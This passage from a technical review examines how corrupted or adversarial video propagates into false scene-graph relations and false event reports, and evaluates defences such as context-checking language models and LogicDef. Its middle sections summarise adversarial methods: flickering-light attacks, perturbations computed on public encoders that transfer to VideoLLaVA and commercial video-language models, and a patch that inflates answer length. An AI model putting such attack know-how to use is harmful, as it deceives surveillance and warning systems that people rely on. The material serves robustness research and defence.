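The main results cover DSGDetr in SGCls at severity 3 and STTran in PredCls at severity 5. The main table marks severity only with an "S", which elsewhere in the paper means the share of labels used in training, so the severity is easy to miss. The two tests differ in model, setting and severity, so comparing them cannot show how much of the damage comes from wrong object labels.

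Peddi and colleagues did not test SGDet under corruption. In both settings they tested, the models received the correct boxes in every frame, however foggy it was. The scores therefore don't reflect any cups a detector would have missed, and DSGDetr's tracker had accurate boxes to link. A complete system, which has to detect the objects itself, would probably do worse.

The description of the test also leaves out whether a corruption stayed constant over a clip, which could matter a great deal for a model that combines frames. If sensor noise has a standard deviation of 25, averaging four frames halves it to 12.5 when the noise changes independently from frame to frame, but leaves it at 25 when the pattern is the same in all four. Real corruptions include both kinds, since sensor noise changes constantly but a water drop can stay on the lens for minutes.

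The results also do not include videos that are clear at first, then corrupted for a few frames, then clear again. Such a test would show whether the models recover after the corrupted frames or carry errors forward.

### ImparTail: ignoring most of the common labels

In Action Genome, a few predicates account for most of the labels. A model with ordinary training therefore learns mainly from these and tends to choose them when it is unsure. ImparTail counteracts this by leaving many of the common labels out of the loss:

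L = Σ (1 − m) · L_p

Here L_p is the ordinary loss for one relation label, and m is 1 if the label is masked and 0 otherwise. A masked label contributes nothing to training in that epoch (one pass through the training data). The method still uses the video frames and object labels, and it adds no components to the model.

ImparTail sets a total number of labels to keep and divides it about equally among the predicates. Suppose a small dataset has 600 labels for "in front of", 360 for "holding" and 40 for "drinking from", and the method keeps 10% of them. It then keeps about 33 of each, which is 83% of the "drinking from" labels but under 6% of the "in front of" labels. The method draws a new sample for each epoch, so training uses different labels for the common predicates over time.

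One algorithm listing in the appendix masks the sampled labels instead of keeping them. This would remove the rare predicates first, so it is probably a mistake.

Peddi and colleagues first planned to increase the masking gradually, but found that masking 90% of the labels from the start worked about as well. The next table shows how the amount of masking affected STTran on clean video in PredCls. Each person-object pair could have only one predicate of each type, a rule the paper calls "with constraint".

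| Labels kept | R@20 | mR@20 |
|---|---|---|
| All (ordinary training) | 69.9% | 34.7% |
| 70% | 64.8% | 39.7% |
| 40% | 60.2% | 43.6% |
| 10% | 60.8% | 52.7% |

Mean recall rose by about half, while ordinary recall fell by 13%. That loss is large enough to matter for a system that mostly encounters common relations, though Peddi and colleagues describe it as slight.

### DSGDetr when it has to label the objects

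The table below gives DSGDetr's mR@20 in SGCls, with constraint, at severity 3. Brackets show the share of the clean score that each version kept.

| Test videos | Ordinary training | ImparTail |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 28.1 | 36.0 |
| Changed brightness | 25.7 (91%) | 33.2 (92%) |
| Fog | 24.9 (89%) | 31.8 (88%) |
| Pixelation | 23.3 (83%) | 30.5 (85%) |
| Gaussian blur | 22.8 (81%) | 28.7 (80%) |
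| Defocus blur | 22.6 (80%) | 28.1 (78%) |
| Changed contrast | 21.8 (78%) | 27.7 (77%) |
| Spatter | 20.3 (72%) | 27.4 (76%) |
| Frost | 18.5 (66%) | 25.0 (69%) |
| Speckle noise | 13.7 (49%) | 19.3 (54%) |
| Sun glare | 13.2 (47%) | 19.4 (54%) |
| Shot noise | 10.8 (38%) | 16.5 (46%) |
| Gaussian noise | 10.3 (37%) | 14.9 (41%) |
| Impulse noise | 9.4 (33%) | 13.7 (38%) |

Fog lowered the scores only a little, but glare halved them and most kinds of noise lowered them even more. Tracking objects over time evidently did not protect DSGDetr from noise, even with correct boxes. Testing a version without the tracker under the same conditions would show whether tracking helped at all.

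ImparTail has the higher score in every row, but much of its lead already existed on clean video. Its relative lead is the product of two ratios:

lead under corruption = lead on clean video × (share kept with ImparTail / share kept with ordinary training)

Under Gaussian noise, ImparTail's score was 1.45 times that of ordinary training. Its higher clean score accounts for a factor of 1.28, and its better robustness for a factor of 1.13. In fog, its score was 1.28 times that of ordinary training, entirely because of the higher clean score. Averaged over the 13 corruptions in the table, DSGDetr kept 65% of its clean score with ordinary training and 68% with ImparTail.

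In this test, DSGDetr lost more points under corruption when trained with ImparTail than with ordinary training, although Peddi and colleagues conclude that models trained with ImparTail lose less. Gaussian noise lowered its score by 17.8 points with ordinary training and 21.1 with ImparTail, and the loss was also larger with ImparTail for each of the other 12 corruptions. The model kept a somewhat larger share of its score with ImparTail under noise and glare. Under blur, fog and contrast it kept a larger share with ordinary training, but only by 1 or 2 percentage points. The tables give no margins of error, so differences this small may be chance.

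### STTran with the correct labels

The results for STTran support the claim of better robustness much more clearly. These are its mR@20 scores in PredCls, again with constraint but at severity 5:

| Test videos | Ordinary training | ImparTail |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.7 | 52.7 |
| Changed brightness | 32.0 (92%) | 50.4 (96%) |
| Fog | 30.2 (87%) | 50.9 (97%) |
| Frost | 29.2 (84%) | 49.0 (93%) |
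| Sun glare | 25.1 (72%) | 47.5 (90%) |
| Gaussian noise | 22.3 (64%) | 43.8 (83%) |

Under Gaussian noise, ImparTail almost doubled the score. Its lead on clean video accounts for a factor of 1.52, and its better robustness for a factor of 1.29. Its lead in points was also larger under each of the five corruptions than on clean video.

Peddi and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that balanced training stops the model from relying too heavily on the most frequent patterns, so it learns features that still work in poor conditions. The other is that the model learns which relations tend to occur together, such as "sitting on" and "beneath", and uses these associations to infer relations that are unclear in the video.

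Under the second explanation, the model fills in relations from associations. This can add true relations to a scene graph, but it can also add false ones, and the corrupted image offers little evidence to correct them. If noise hides a person's hand, for example, a model that links cups with drinking may report (person, drinking from, cup) when the person is only holding the cup.

A high mean recall does not rule this out. In an extreme hypothetical case, the image is useless and a model has to guess one contact predicate from the object's label. The test has 100 frames with a cup, 100 with a notebook and 100 with a phone. The person is holding the object in every frame except for ten where they are drinking from the cup and ten where they are writing on the notebook.

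| Guessing rule | Recall | Mean recall | False relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Holding" for every object | 93% | 33% | 20 of 300 |
| "Drinking from" for cups, "writing on" for notebooks, "holding" for phones | 40% | 79% | 180 of 300 |

The second rule more than doubles mean recall and produces nine times as many false relations. ImparTail's effect must be far milder, since its ordinary recall falls much less, but some of its advantage under noise could come from better-balanced guesses. Running both versions on blank frames with the correct boxes and labels would show how high they can score without any visual information.

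### Where ordinary recall falls

For corrupted videos, Peddi and colleagues report ordinary recall only under the rule that allows any number of predicates per pair ("no constraint"). The figures are therefore comparable with clean scores under the same rule, but not with the constrained scores above. The table gives R@10 in per cent, with ordinary training first and ImparTail second:

| Test videos | DSGDetr, SGCls, severity 3 | STTran, PredCls, severity 5 |
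|---|---|---|
| Clean | 55.5 → 50.2 | 73.2 → 67.5 |
| Changed brightness | 50.8 → 45.5 | 71.3 → 65.9 |
| Fog | 47.8 → 42.6 | 70.2 → 64.8 |
| Frost | 34.5 → 31.9 | 69.4 → 62.2 |
| Sun glare | 26.3 → 25.8 | 66.7 → 57.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 20.9 → 21.0 | 64.2 → 62.5 |

ImparTail lowered R@10 in all but one of these comparisons. The largest loss was for STTran in sun glare, where recall fell by 13%.

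Recall does not usually count unmatched relations, but these losses imply that there were more of them. Both versions fill ten places, so the one that finds fewer annotated relations must include more relations that match no annotation. In a frame with seven annotated relations, an R@10 of 66.7% corresponds to about 4.7 matches and one of 57.9% to about 4.1. In glare, STTran therefore ranked about 0.6 more unmatched relations in the top ten for such a frame after training with ImparTail. Some of them may be true relations that the annotators did not label, but there is no sign that ImparTail reduced the number of false relations here.

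However, DSGDetr's R@50, which counts more predictions, was higher with ImparTail under Gaussian noise (30.1% against 26.8%) and in glare (38.5% against 34.7%), and about the same in fog. So with ImparTail the model still found about as many of the annotated relations or more, but ranked fewer of them near the top. STTran's R@50 in PredCls was at least 98% in every case, which leaves almost no room for differences.

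Under Gaussian noise, STTran with ordinary training kept 88% of its clean recall (R@10) but only 69% of its clean mean recall (mR@10), so it mainly lost rare predicates, which are harder to guess from the object labels. With ImparTail, it kept 93% of its clean R@10 and 88% of its clean mR@10.

In a test where it had to label the objects itself, DSGDetr kept 38% of its R@10 and 39% of its mR@10 under the same type of noise. Common relations suffered about as much as rare ones. This would be expected if most of the damage came from wrong object labels, because a wrong label makes any triplet false. To confirm this, researchers would need to compare both settings for the same model at the same severity.

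### Predicting relations that have not happened yet

Peddi and colleagues also tested scene graph anticipation, in which a model receives the first part of a video and predicts the relations in later frames. Given frames of the person reaching for the cup, it might predict (person, holding, cup) and then (person, drinking from, cup). The model assumes that the objects in the frames it receives will remain in the scene. Corruption can affect the predictions only through these frames, and the model can't use the later frames to correct a mistake.

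The models are extended versions of STTran and DSGDetr. In STTran++ and DSGDetr++, for example, an additional transformer predicts how the relations will develop, and separate classifiers handle present and future relations. All four models received half of each video and the correct boxes for that half, but had to label the objects themselves. The table gives mR@20 with constraint, with ordinary training first and ImparTail second:

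| Model | Gaussian noise | Frost | Changed brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| STTran+ | 8.4 → 5.4 | 9.0 → 8.7 | 12.1 → 12.5 |
| DSGDetr+ | 5.8 → 8.0 | 9.9 → 13.3 | 13.5 → 17.2 |
| STTran++ | 6.4 → 10.2 | 10.5 → 15.3 | 14.1 → 19.3 |
| DSGDetr++ | 6.1 → 8.8 | 10.8 → 14.4 | 14.7 → 18.1 |

ImparTail helped three of the four models under all three corruptions, but it lowered STTran+'s score by 36% under Gaussian noise and by 3% under frost. STTran+ scored almost the same with and without ImparTail when brightness was changed, so a poor score on clean video is unlikely to explain the drop under noise. Training with ImparTail seems to have made this model less robust. Peddi and colleagues do not explain why.

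For the other models, the improvement again came mostly from better clean scores. On clean video, ImparTail raised STTran++ from 15.8 to 22.0 and DSGDetr++ from 16.3 to 20.1. The shares they kept under corruption were:

| Model and training | Gaussian noise | Frost | Changed brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| STTran++, ordinary | 41% | 66% | 89% |
| STTran++, ImparTail | 46% | 70% | 88% |
| DSGDetr++, ordinary | 37% | 66% | 90% |
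| DSGDetr++, ImparTail | 44% | 72% | 90% |

These shares are close to those for DSGDetr in SGCls. The table of anticipation results omits the corruption severity, so it is unclear whether predicting future relations is more or less sensitive to corruption than recognising present ones.

ImparTail also slightly lowered scores in a few of the main tests on clean video. One was for SceneSayerSDE, a model that predicts future relations by solving a differential equation. When the model received half of each video with correct boxes and labels, its mR@20 fell from 21.7 to 21.2. The appendix lists the same 21.2 for a run that masked only 60% of the labels, and 33.4 for one that masked 90%. ImparTail therefore seems able to help this model more on clean video than the main table suggests, but masking 90% of the labels also lowered its ordinary R@20 from 47.4 to 37.9.

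## From wrong relations to wrong events

An event recogniser can use the scene graph, the pixels or both. The one that Ji and colleagues built for Action Genome uses both. How much a false edge harms its predictions depends on how it combines the graphs over time and how much it relies on them.

### A bank of scene graphs

The recogniser writes each frame's grid of 875 cells as a list f_t, and the lists for all frames form a feature bank:

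F = [f_1, f_2, ..., f_T]

Separately, a 3D convolutional network, which processes several frames as one block, extracts features from a short clip, while the bank supplies the longer context. Ji and colleagues describe several ways to combine the two, including averaging each cell over time, taking its maximum, and using a form of attention that weights some frames more than others.

Suppose a bank covers 30 frames, and one of them contains a false (person, holding, phone) with a confidence of 0.9. If the cell is otherwise empty, averaging reduces the error to 0.03. Taking the maximum keeps it at 0.9, the value it would have if the person had held a phone throughout.

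The next table compares four recognisers on Charades. All use the same type of 3D network.

| Input besides the short clip | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| None | 37.5% |
| Bank of ordinary video features | 42.5% |
| Bank of predicted scene graphs | 44.3% |
| Bank of annotated scene graphs | 60.3% |

Predicted graphs improved on the ordinary bank by 1.8 points, and annotated graphs added another 16.0. The 16-point gap comes from missing relations and mislabelled objects as well as wrong edges.

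The annotated graphs also contain hints about the answer. The annotators knew which action they were labelling, watched the surrounding clip, and drew boxes only around the objects involved. If a room contains a table, a chair, two cups and a broom, and the annotation includes only the broom, the person is probably using it. A perfect scene graph model would detect all five objects, which would remove the hint. In this respect, the gap overstates what better predictions could achieve.

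Another limitation has the opposite effect. Annotated graphs exist for only a few frames of each video, so Ji and colleagues warn that 60.3% is not an upper limit. The experiment therefore can't measure how much a false edge lowers the score. A better test would add false edges to the annotated graphs, a few at a time, and record the score after each addition.

The harm from a corrupted graph may also grow as the recogniser learns to use graphs. Ji and colleagues trained it on 20 new actions with very few examples of each. Annotated graphs raised the score from 28.8% to 30.4% with one example per action, and from 42.7% to 50.5% with ten.

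### Corrupted video without a scene graph

Most action recognisers work directly from pixels, so they have no scene graph edges to get wrong, but they can still detect events that did not happen. *A Large-scale Robustness Analysis of Video Action Recognition Models* (Schiappa, Biyani and colleagues, 2022) tests six such models on video with 18 kinds of change at five severities, including noise, blur, compression, camera movement, and frozen or reordered frames.

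The results differ sharply between two of the datasets. Kinetics-400 has 400 kinds of action in clips of about ten seconds. Something-Something v2 has 174 actions with everyday objects, and many of them turn into a different action when the video runs backwards. The table gives the share of clean accuracy that four models kept, averaged over the five severities:

| Change | Dataset | I3D | SlowFast | X3D | Timesformer |
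|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Kinetics | 46% | 36% | 49% | 75% |
| Gaussian noise | Something-Something | 42% | 12% | 57% | 46% |
| Frozen frames | Kinetics | 96% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| Frozen frames | Something-Something | 43% | 49% | 65% | 76% |
| Reversed order | Kinetics | 96% | 92% | 95% | 96% |
| Reversed order | Something-Something | 23% | 22% | 26% | 46% |

Timesformer is a transformer, and the other three models are convolutional networks. Schiappa and colleagues conclude that transformers are generally more robust. That holds for noise on Kinetics, but X3D withstood noise better on Something-Something, whose actions are closer to the relations in a scene graph.

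If a clip shows someone picking up a cup, the reversed clip shows them putting it down. A model that predicts "putting down" is right about the reversed clip but wrong according to the original label. The low scores on reversed Something-Something videos are therefore partly a sign of correct behaviour. The high scores on reversed Kinetics videos suggest that the models hardly use the order of events there, and a system needs that order to distinguish taking a bag from returning it.

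Under noise, SlowFast also made a consistent error on Something-Something, labelling most clips "Showing something next to something" whatever the person was doing. When the order of the frames changed, its most common wrong answers were "Hitting something with something" and "Stacking number of something".

Schiappa and colleagues also trained a convolutional network, ResNet-50, and a transformer, MViT, on altered videos. This helped the ResNet-50 more, including on 4,708 real clips with unusual lighting, scenery or other differences. But training on a mixture of spatial and temporal changes made the ResNet-50 less robust. Larger models were not reliably more robust, and *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) reports the same for vision-language models.

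### An attack with a light bulb

An attacker can cause similar failures by changing the light in a room. Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, added one colour to each whole frame and varied it from frame to frame. For a 90-frame clip, the attacker chooses only 270 numbers, one each for red, green and blue in every frame.

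The attack minimises

ℓ(F(X + δ), t) + λ(β₁D₁(δ) + β₂D₂(δ))

where X is the video, δ the flicker, F the recogniser and t the correct label. The loss ℓ falls as another label overtakes the correct one. D₁ penalises large colour changes and D₂ penalises abrupt ones, which people notice more easily.

Pony and colleagues tested the attack mainly on I3D with Kinetics videos, and counted only videos that the model had classified correctly before:

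| Flicker pattern | Videos misclassified | Average colour change |
|---|---|---|
| Computed for each video | 100% | 1.0% |
| One for each action | 90.2% | 13.0% |
| One for all videos | 93.0% | 15.5% |
| One for all videos, starting at any moment | 83.1% | 18.0% |

The last pattern is the most practical because the attacker doesn't need to synchronise the light with the camera. With changes of up to 20% of the colour range, the pattern for all videos fooled I3D 93.0% of the time, but random flicker with the same extremes also fooled it 48.0% of the time. With a limit of 5%, the rates fell to 26.2% and 12.2%.

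Pony and colleagues then played such patterns through an LED bulb while a person performed actions in front of a camera. In one example, the model's label changed from "ironing" to "drawing". The correct label returned only after the light had stopped flickering and 90 clean frames had replaced the old ones in the model's buffer. The demonstration used example videos, so it doesn't establish a success rate for real rooms. The universal pattern was also visible to people. Pony and colleagues left defences to future work.

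A scene graph might resist this attack better, because flicker only changes the colour of each frame if a model processes frames separately. Peddi and colleagues found that changes in brightness did little harm to video scene graph models. But Ji and colleagues' recogniser also uses a 3D network related to I3D, so flicker could still affect its output through the video features.

### Attacks through a public video encoder

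Developers often train a recogniser on top of a freely available video encoder, a network that turns frames into features. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) showed in *From Pretrain to Pain* that an attacker who has only the encoder can still disrupt the finished system. Their attack needs no action labels. It changes the pixels to move each frame's features away from their clean values. A second part of the attack contrasts features across frames, and a third makes neighbouring frames less alike.

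They computed perturbations on the encoder VideoMAE, with a limit of 8 out of 255, and tested four models that label actions and mark when each one starts and ends. The videos came from Charades, the collection behind Action Genome. The table gives mean average precision in per cent, with a basic step-by-step attack on the same encoder for comparison:

| Model | Clean | Basic attack | Strongest version of the new attack |
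|---|---|---|---|
| ActionFormer | 30.36 | 4.64 | 3.00 |
| TriDet | 29.51 | 4.15 | 3.04 |
| DyFADet | 30.07 | 4.00 | 3.76 |
| AdaTAD | 36.05 | 10.10 | 5.71 |

The basic attack already removed about four fifths of the average score. The first three models use frozen features, so an attacker with the same encoder has the most important part of the system, even without knowing the model's task. AdaTAD is a harder test because its training adjusted the encoder.

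The part of the attack that makes neighbouring frames less alike contributed little. On THUMOS14, another action dataset, average precision under one version of the attack was 3.32% with all three parts, 4.00% without this part, and 9.90% without the part that contrasts features. Both missed and invented actions lower average precision, so these scores do not measure how many false events the attack produced.

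#### Video-language models

Video-language models answer questions about a clip in words, and many use public encoders too. Lu and colleagues computed perturbations on LanguageBind and applied them to VideoLLaVA, which uses it as a video encoder. Success here means that a correct answer became wrong:

| Type of question | Basic attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained action | 53.1% | 79.0% |
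| Object interaction | 37.1% | 68.0% |
| Action sequence | 38.0% | 47.8% |
| State change | 6.3% | 20.0% |
| Average of 20 types | 29.5% | 42.1% |

Questions about how people interact with objects were among the most vulnerable. But the attacker did not choose which wrong answer resulted, so the attack is closer to erasing a relation than to imposing one. A random-noise control would help here too.

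The attack also transferred to commercial models. Using perturbations computed on SigLIP, another public encoder, and limited to 16 out of 255, it changed 48.8% of Gemini-2.0-flash's correct answers about actions and 33.3% of GPT5-mini's. These tests used samples of 100 videos, so the margin of error for GPT5-mini is at least nine points either way. Both models have successors that may respond differently.

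Other attacks target the text a model generates. *CAVALRY-V* (2025) trains a generator to perturb videos in ways that disrupt text generation. *VidDoS* (2026) applies one patch to all videos to lengthen the model's answers. Video-LLaVA's answers grew from about 31 tokens to 463, with an 11.6-fold time overhead. The attack is meant to exhaust computing resources rather than forge an event, but a warning system delayed by a long answer could report a real event too late.

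#### Defences for event recognition

Lu and colleagues also tested their attack against defences that alter the input video, but only to see how well it resists them. *Multimodal Attack Detection for Action Recognition Models* (2024) describes defences for video recognition as scarce and proposes one. A vision-language model scores how well the video fits each action, and the system flags the video as adversarial if these scores disagree with the recogniser's prediction. The check depends on the two models failing differently. If they share an encoder, a perturbation computed on it could mislead both in the same way.

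The same paper describes an older defence that shuffles the frames before the recogniser processes them. Schiappa and colleagues found that when frames were shuffled within short segments, four models kept 89% to 96% of their accuracy on Kinetics, but I3D and SlowFast kept only 56% and 58% of theirs on Something-Something. The defence would therefore probably reduce accuracy most for events defined by their order in time, such as taking a bag.

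### A rule for "took the bag"

A system can use explicit rules instead of a trained recogniser to find events in a graph. *A Probabilistic Logic Programming Event Calculus* (2012) presents such rules for surveillance videos. In its rule for leaving an object, the event starts when a motionless object first appears within 30 pixels of a person, and continues until the object disappears. One false detection of a bag beside someone would start this event.

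The following rule for taking a bag is invented, but uses two of Action Genome's predicates:

took(P, B, t) if (P, not contacting, B) at t − 1 and (P, holding, B) at t

Suppose a man stands beside a bag for ten seconds, or 250 frames, without touching it. The graph is correct except in frame 120, where "holding" replaces "not contacting". The rule reports that he took the bag. In frame 121 the correct relation returns, so a matching rule for putting the bag down would report a second false event.

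An obvious precaution is to require "holding" in three consecutive frames. If the model wrongly reports "holding" in 1% of frames, the chance of at least one false event in the clip depends on whether the errors cluster:

| Errors in the 250 frames | One frame required | Three consecutive frames required |
|---|---|---|
| Independent from frame to frame | 92% | 0.02% |
| Clustered, each with an 80% chance of continuing into the next frame | 40% | 28% |

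Requiring three frames almost eliminates isolated errors but does much less against clustered ones. Errors are likely to cluster because successive frames show nearly the same scene, and glare or a hand in front of the bag can last for many frames. An attacker who perturbs every frame can produce the same false edge for as long as the rule requires, so the rule only stops attacks that succeed briefly.

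The rule also fails completely when the false edge is "not contacting". Suppose a woman carries her own bag throughout the clip, and the model outputs "not contacting" in frame 120. From frame 121 on, "holding" is correct and lasts far longer than three frames, so the rule falsely detects that she has just taken the bag. An attacker could cause this by suppressing a true relation in one frame, which is usually easier than imposing a false one. To prevent this, the rule must also require "not contacting" to last for several frames.

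Rules that require a relation to appear in more consecutive frames miss more real events. Suppose someone holds the bag for five frames, and the model has an independent 80% chance of recognising "holding" in each. A rule that needs one frame detects the event almost every time, a rule that needs three in a row detects it 72% of the time, and a rule that needs all five detects it 33% of the time.

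#### Adding up weak evidence

A system can also keep the confidences and let repeated evidence raise the probability of an event. In the 2012 paper's version, each new piece of evidence with probability p changes the event's probability P to

P_new = 1 − (1 − P)(1 − p)

In one of its examples, the event is two people walking together. The first evidence has a probability of 0.70 × 0.46 = 0.322, since both must be walking. Further evidence 20 frames later, with a probability of 0.40, raises the event's probability to 0.593. The system reports events above 0.5, so it now reports this one.

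The paper tested this approach by attaching random confidences to facts that human annotators had recorded from 28 videos. The probabilistic rules recognised meeting, moving together and fighting more accurately than rules that discarded facts with confidence below 0.5 and treated the rest as certain. Weak but repeated evidence helped them recover real events.

The same calculation can turn a weak false edge into a false event. If "holding" has a confidence of only 0.1 in every frame, the event's confidence passes 0.5 after seven frames, or 0.28 seconds. This happens because the formula treats each frame as independent evidence, although all seven may repeat one error. The paper warns that such accumulation could cause many false positives. An attacker would not need to make "holding" the most likely predicate in any frame. A rule that requires a confidence of at least 0.5 in three consecutive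 frames would not report this event.

Rules make errors easier to trace. An operator can look up which relation in which frame triggered "took the bag" and compare it with the video. When SlowFast labels a noisy clip "Showing something next to something", it provides no such record. But its label doesn't depend on any single edge, and a disturbance in one frame must change the features enough to alter the label for the whole clip.

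### The missing experiment

As of October 2026, no published study appears to follow one perturbation from the detector through the scene graph to a reported event. The patch tests by Ma and colleagues cover the step from pixels to relations, on still images. Lu and colleagues go from pixels to events on video, without a scene graph. The 2012 rules derive events from facts, but they start from human annotations, as does *Probabilistic Event Calculus for Event Recognition* (2012), which uses the same surveillance videos.

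Charades and Action Genome provide most of what such a study would need, since they cover the same videos and label objects, relations and actions. Researchers could perturb a clip, run the recogniser built by Ji and colleagues, and record which entities, edges and action labels changed. They could then run it twice more, once with graphs from the perturbed clip and video features from the clean one, and once with the reverse. If a false action appeared only with the graphs from the perturbed clip, the false relations or objects in them would probably have caused it.

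## Defences that check objects against their relations

A wrong object label often leads to false relations, so a defence can check each label against the objects and relations around it. A label that fits badly with them may be wrong. A train on a kitchen table, for example, is probably a labelling error, whether an attacker or a poor detector caused it.

Defences for still images compare an object with the rest of the scene. Some only flag a suspected attack, while others also try to recover the correct label. On video, a defence can also check whether an object moves the way its label suggests.

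### Describing a scene as a sentence

*Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) turns a detector's output into a sentence in an artificial language. It divides the image into a three-by-three grid and represents each detected object as one word, which combines the object's class label with the number of the cell containing the centre of its box. COCO's 80 classes give a vocabulary of 720 words. A kitchen scene might become "person in cell 5, cup in cell 6, table in cell 8".

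Yin and colleagues trained a small language model on sentences made from the datasets' correct labels. During training, they hid some of the words and had the model predict them from the others. To check a new image, the defence hides each word in turn and records the probability that the model gives it. The lowest of these probabilities is the image's score:

score = min over i of p(w_i | all other words)

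The defence flags the image if the score is below a chosen threshold. Suppose the model gives the person a probability of 0.35, the table 0.30 and the cup 0.20, so the score is the lowest of these, 0.20. If an attack changes the cup to a train, the score might drop to 0.001. Changing it to a knife might only lower the score to 0.15, because knives are common in kitchens.

Using the minimum lets one implausible object raise an alarm, but makes false alarms more likely in crowded scenes. If each object in a clean image had an independent 2% chance of falling below the threshold, an image with three objects would trigger a false alarm 6% of the time and one with twenty objects 33% of the time.

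The sentence does not include predicates such as "holding". Yin and colleagues decided against using a full scene graph because relation predictors were too unreliable, even on clean images. Their defence therefore uses only which objects appear together and roughly where they are. Detection was worse for all three kinds of attack when they ignored position.

#### Hidden objects are the hardest to notice

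The tests used perturbations of up to 10 out of 255 against Faster R-CNN and YOLO. Between 78% and 96% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the detector, dataset and goal.

Yin and colleagues report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random attacked image looks more suspicious to the defence than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect defence gives 1. The table compares their defence with feature squeezing, an input transformation that flags an image if simplifying its colours and smoothing it changes the detector's output. The language model's AUC comes first in each cell:

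| Images and detector | Mislabelled object | Hidden object | Invented object |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, Faster R-CNN | 0.88 / 0.53 | 0.74 / 0.52 | 0.88 / 0.52 |
| VOC, YOLO | 0.89 / 0.77 | 0.74 / 0.75 | 0.90 / 0.79 |
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | 0.84 / 0.60 | 0.55 / 0.74 | 0.85 / 0.60 |
| COCO, YOLO | 0.86 / 0.66 | 0.55 / 0.60 | 0.88 / 0.67 |

The language model was clearly better at detecting mislabelled and invented objects. For hidden objects on COCO, it did little better than guessing. COCO images contain 7.7 objects on average, so the scene usually still makes sense when one is missing. For example, if a cup disappears from a kitchen with a person and a table, the person and table are still plausible together.

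An earlier defence by the same group, SCEME, also uses the detector's internal image features. On VOC with Faster R-CNN, its AUC was 0.93 for mislabelled objects, 0.95 for hidden ones and 0.87 for invented ones. The new defence's AUC was 5% lower than SCEME's for mislabelled objects and 22% lower for hidden ones, although Yin and colleagues describe it as only 5% worse. The new defence's main advantage is that it works with any detector.

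The paper does not give a detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, which an operator would need. As a rough guide, if the scores of clean and attacked images were normally distributed with the same spread, an AUC of 0.85 would mean detecting about 43% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate, and an AUC of 0.55 would mean detecting about 7%. But many attacked images have scores clustered near zero, so the real scores are not distributed this way and the actual rates could be quite different.

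### Rules that recover a label

*LOGICDEF* (Yang, Kerce and Fekri, 2022) tries to correct a wrong label and explain the correction. It starts with an image whose object boxes are all correct. A classifier labels each box, and a patch covering up to 20% of one object's box causes a wrong label. The defence then uses that object's relations to work out what the object is.

One of the learned rules is

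Airplane(X) ← Has(X, Y) ∧ Engine(Y), with confidence 0.94

It means that if object X has a part Y, and Y is an engine, then X is an airplane. The confidence is the rule's precision, the share of cases in which its conclusion is right. LogicDef combines such rules with the classifier's probabilities:

P_new(class) ∝ P_classifier(class) · exp(π Σ λ_j R_j)

The sum for each class covers the rules whose conclusion is that class. R_j is 1 if the conditions of rule j hold and 0 otherwise, λ_j is the rule's confidence, and π sets how much weight the rules get. Yang and colleagues set π to 20.

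Suppose a patch makes the classifier give "boat" a probability of 0.9 and "airplane" 0.001, but the graph still contains an engine that belongs to the object. If only the engine rule applies, it multiplies the score for "airplane" by exp(20 × 0.94), or about 146 million. The correct label, "airplane", then scores about 146,000, while "boat" stays at 0.9. With this weight, a single rule can override almost any classifier output.

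LogicDef learns most of its rules from the scene graphs in the training data. Another 297 come from ConceptNet, a crowd-sourced collection of common-sense facts such as "a cat has a tail". Many rules apply to several classes; for example, both birds and airplanes have wings. The defence therefore considers only the 15 classes whose typical image features are closest to those of the attacked object. This assumes that the attack has not moved the features too far from the correct class.

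#### Accuracy on Visual Genome

Yang and colleagues tested the defence on Visual Genome's still images with 150 object classes. The unprotected classifier had an accuracy of 36.1% without an attack. A classifier with adversarial training had an accuracy of 15.2% under attack. The table gives LogicDef's accuracy under attack, with relations either predicted by a scene graph model or taken from the annotation:

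| Source of the rules | Predicted relations | Annotated relations |
|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet only | 29.5% | 31.3% |
| Training data only | 31.4% | 33.6% |
| Both | 31.6% | 34.9% |

Yang and colleagues report that LogicDef achieves 97% of the clean accuracy (34.9% against 36.1%) when human annotators supply the relations. With predicted relations, the share falls to 88%, which is still far better than adversarial training. Predicted relations are the more realistic test because the annotators could see what the object was when they described it.

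Even these figures reflect more than how many labels the defence recovered. For buildings, accuracy with predicted relations was 69.4% under attack, higher than the unprotected classifier's 63.9% on clean images. The rules evidently add information that the classifier lacks, so they would probably improve its results on clean images too. A fairer baseline would be the classifier with the same rules and no attack. The main results also omit the unprotected classifier's accuracy under attack, so the exact gain from the defence is unclear. The defence recovered less for cats, with 57.1% accuracy under attack compared with 77.2% on clean images.

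### When the context is wrong or unusual

Both defences assume that the attack leaves enough of the true scene intact. In LogicDef, Yang and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker targets one object and may affect the graph only as a side effect.

Another of their rules identifies a train by its door and the tracks beneath it:

Train(X) ← Has(X, Y) ∧ Door(Y) ∧ On(X, Z) ∧ Tracks(Z)

This rule can correct the train's label if a patch changes only that label to "cat", but it no longer applies if the attacker also changes "tracks" to "street". Labelling the train as a bus would then give a plausible scene with a bus on a street. Other rules might support the wrong label, and the language model would be unlikely to flag it. Perturbations that cover the whole image can change many labels at once, as the mislabelling attack by Chow and colleagues did. Some published attacks, such as ADC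 in 2022, are also designed to keep the context consistent.

Sometimes a single changed label is plausible given the rest of the scene. In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, an attack relabelled a person as a horse in an image that already contained a horse and a person. In another, an attack relabelled a keyboard as a laptop when there was already a laptop next to it. The language model missed both attacks.

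Yin and colleagues argue that such attacks are harder to construct and usually less harmful, since a driving system that mistakes a bus for a car will still avoid it. In a scene graph, however, a plausible error can be the most harmful kind. A weapon-detection system would ignore (person, holding, train) but might raise an alarm at (person, holding, knife).

Unusual scenes cause false alarms. The language model flagged a clean photograph because it contained a boat and a cow, which rarely appear together in the training data. Yin and colleagues suggest adding more varied training sentences, but a system that looks for unusual events will always encounter some combinations for the first time.

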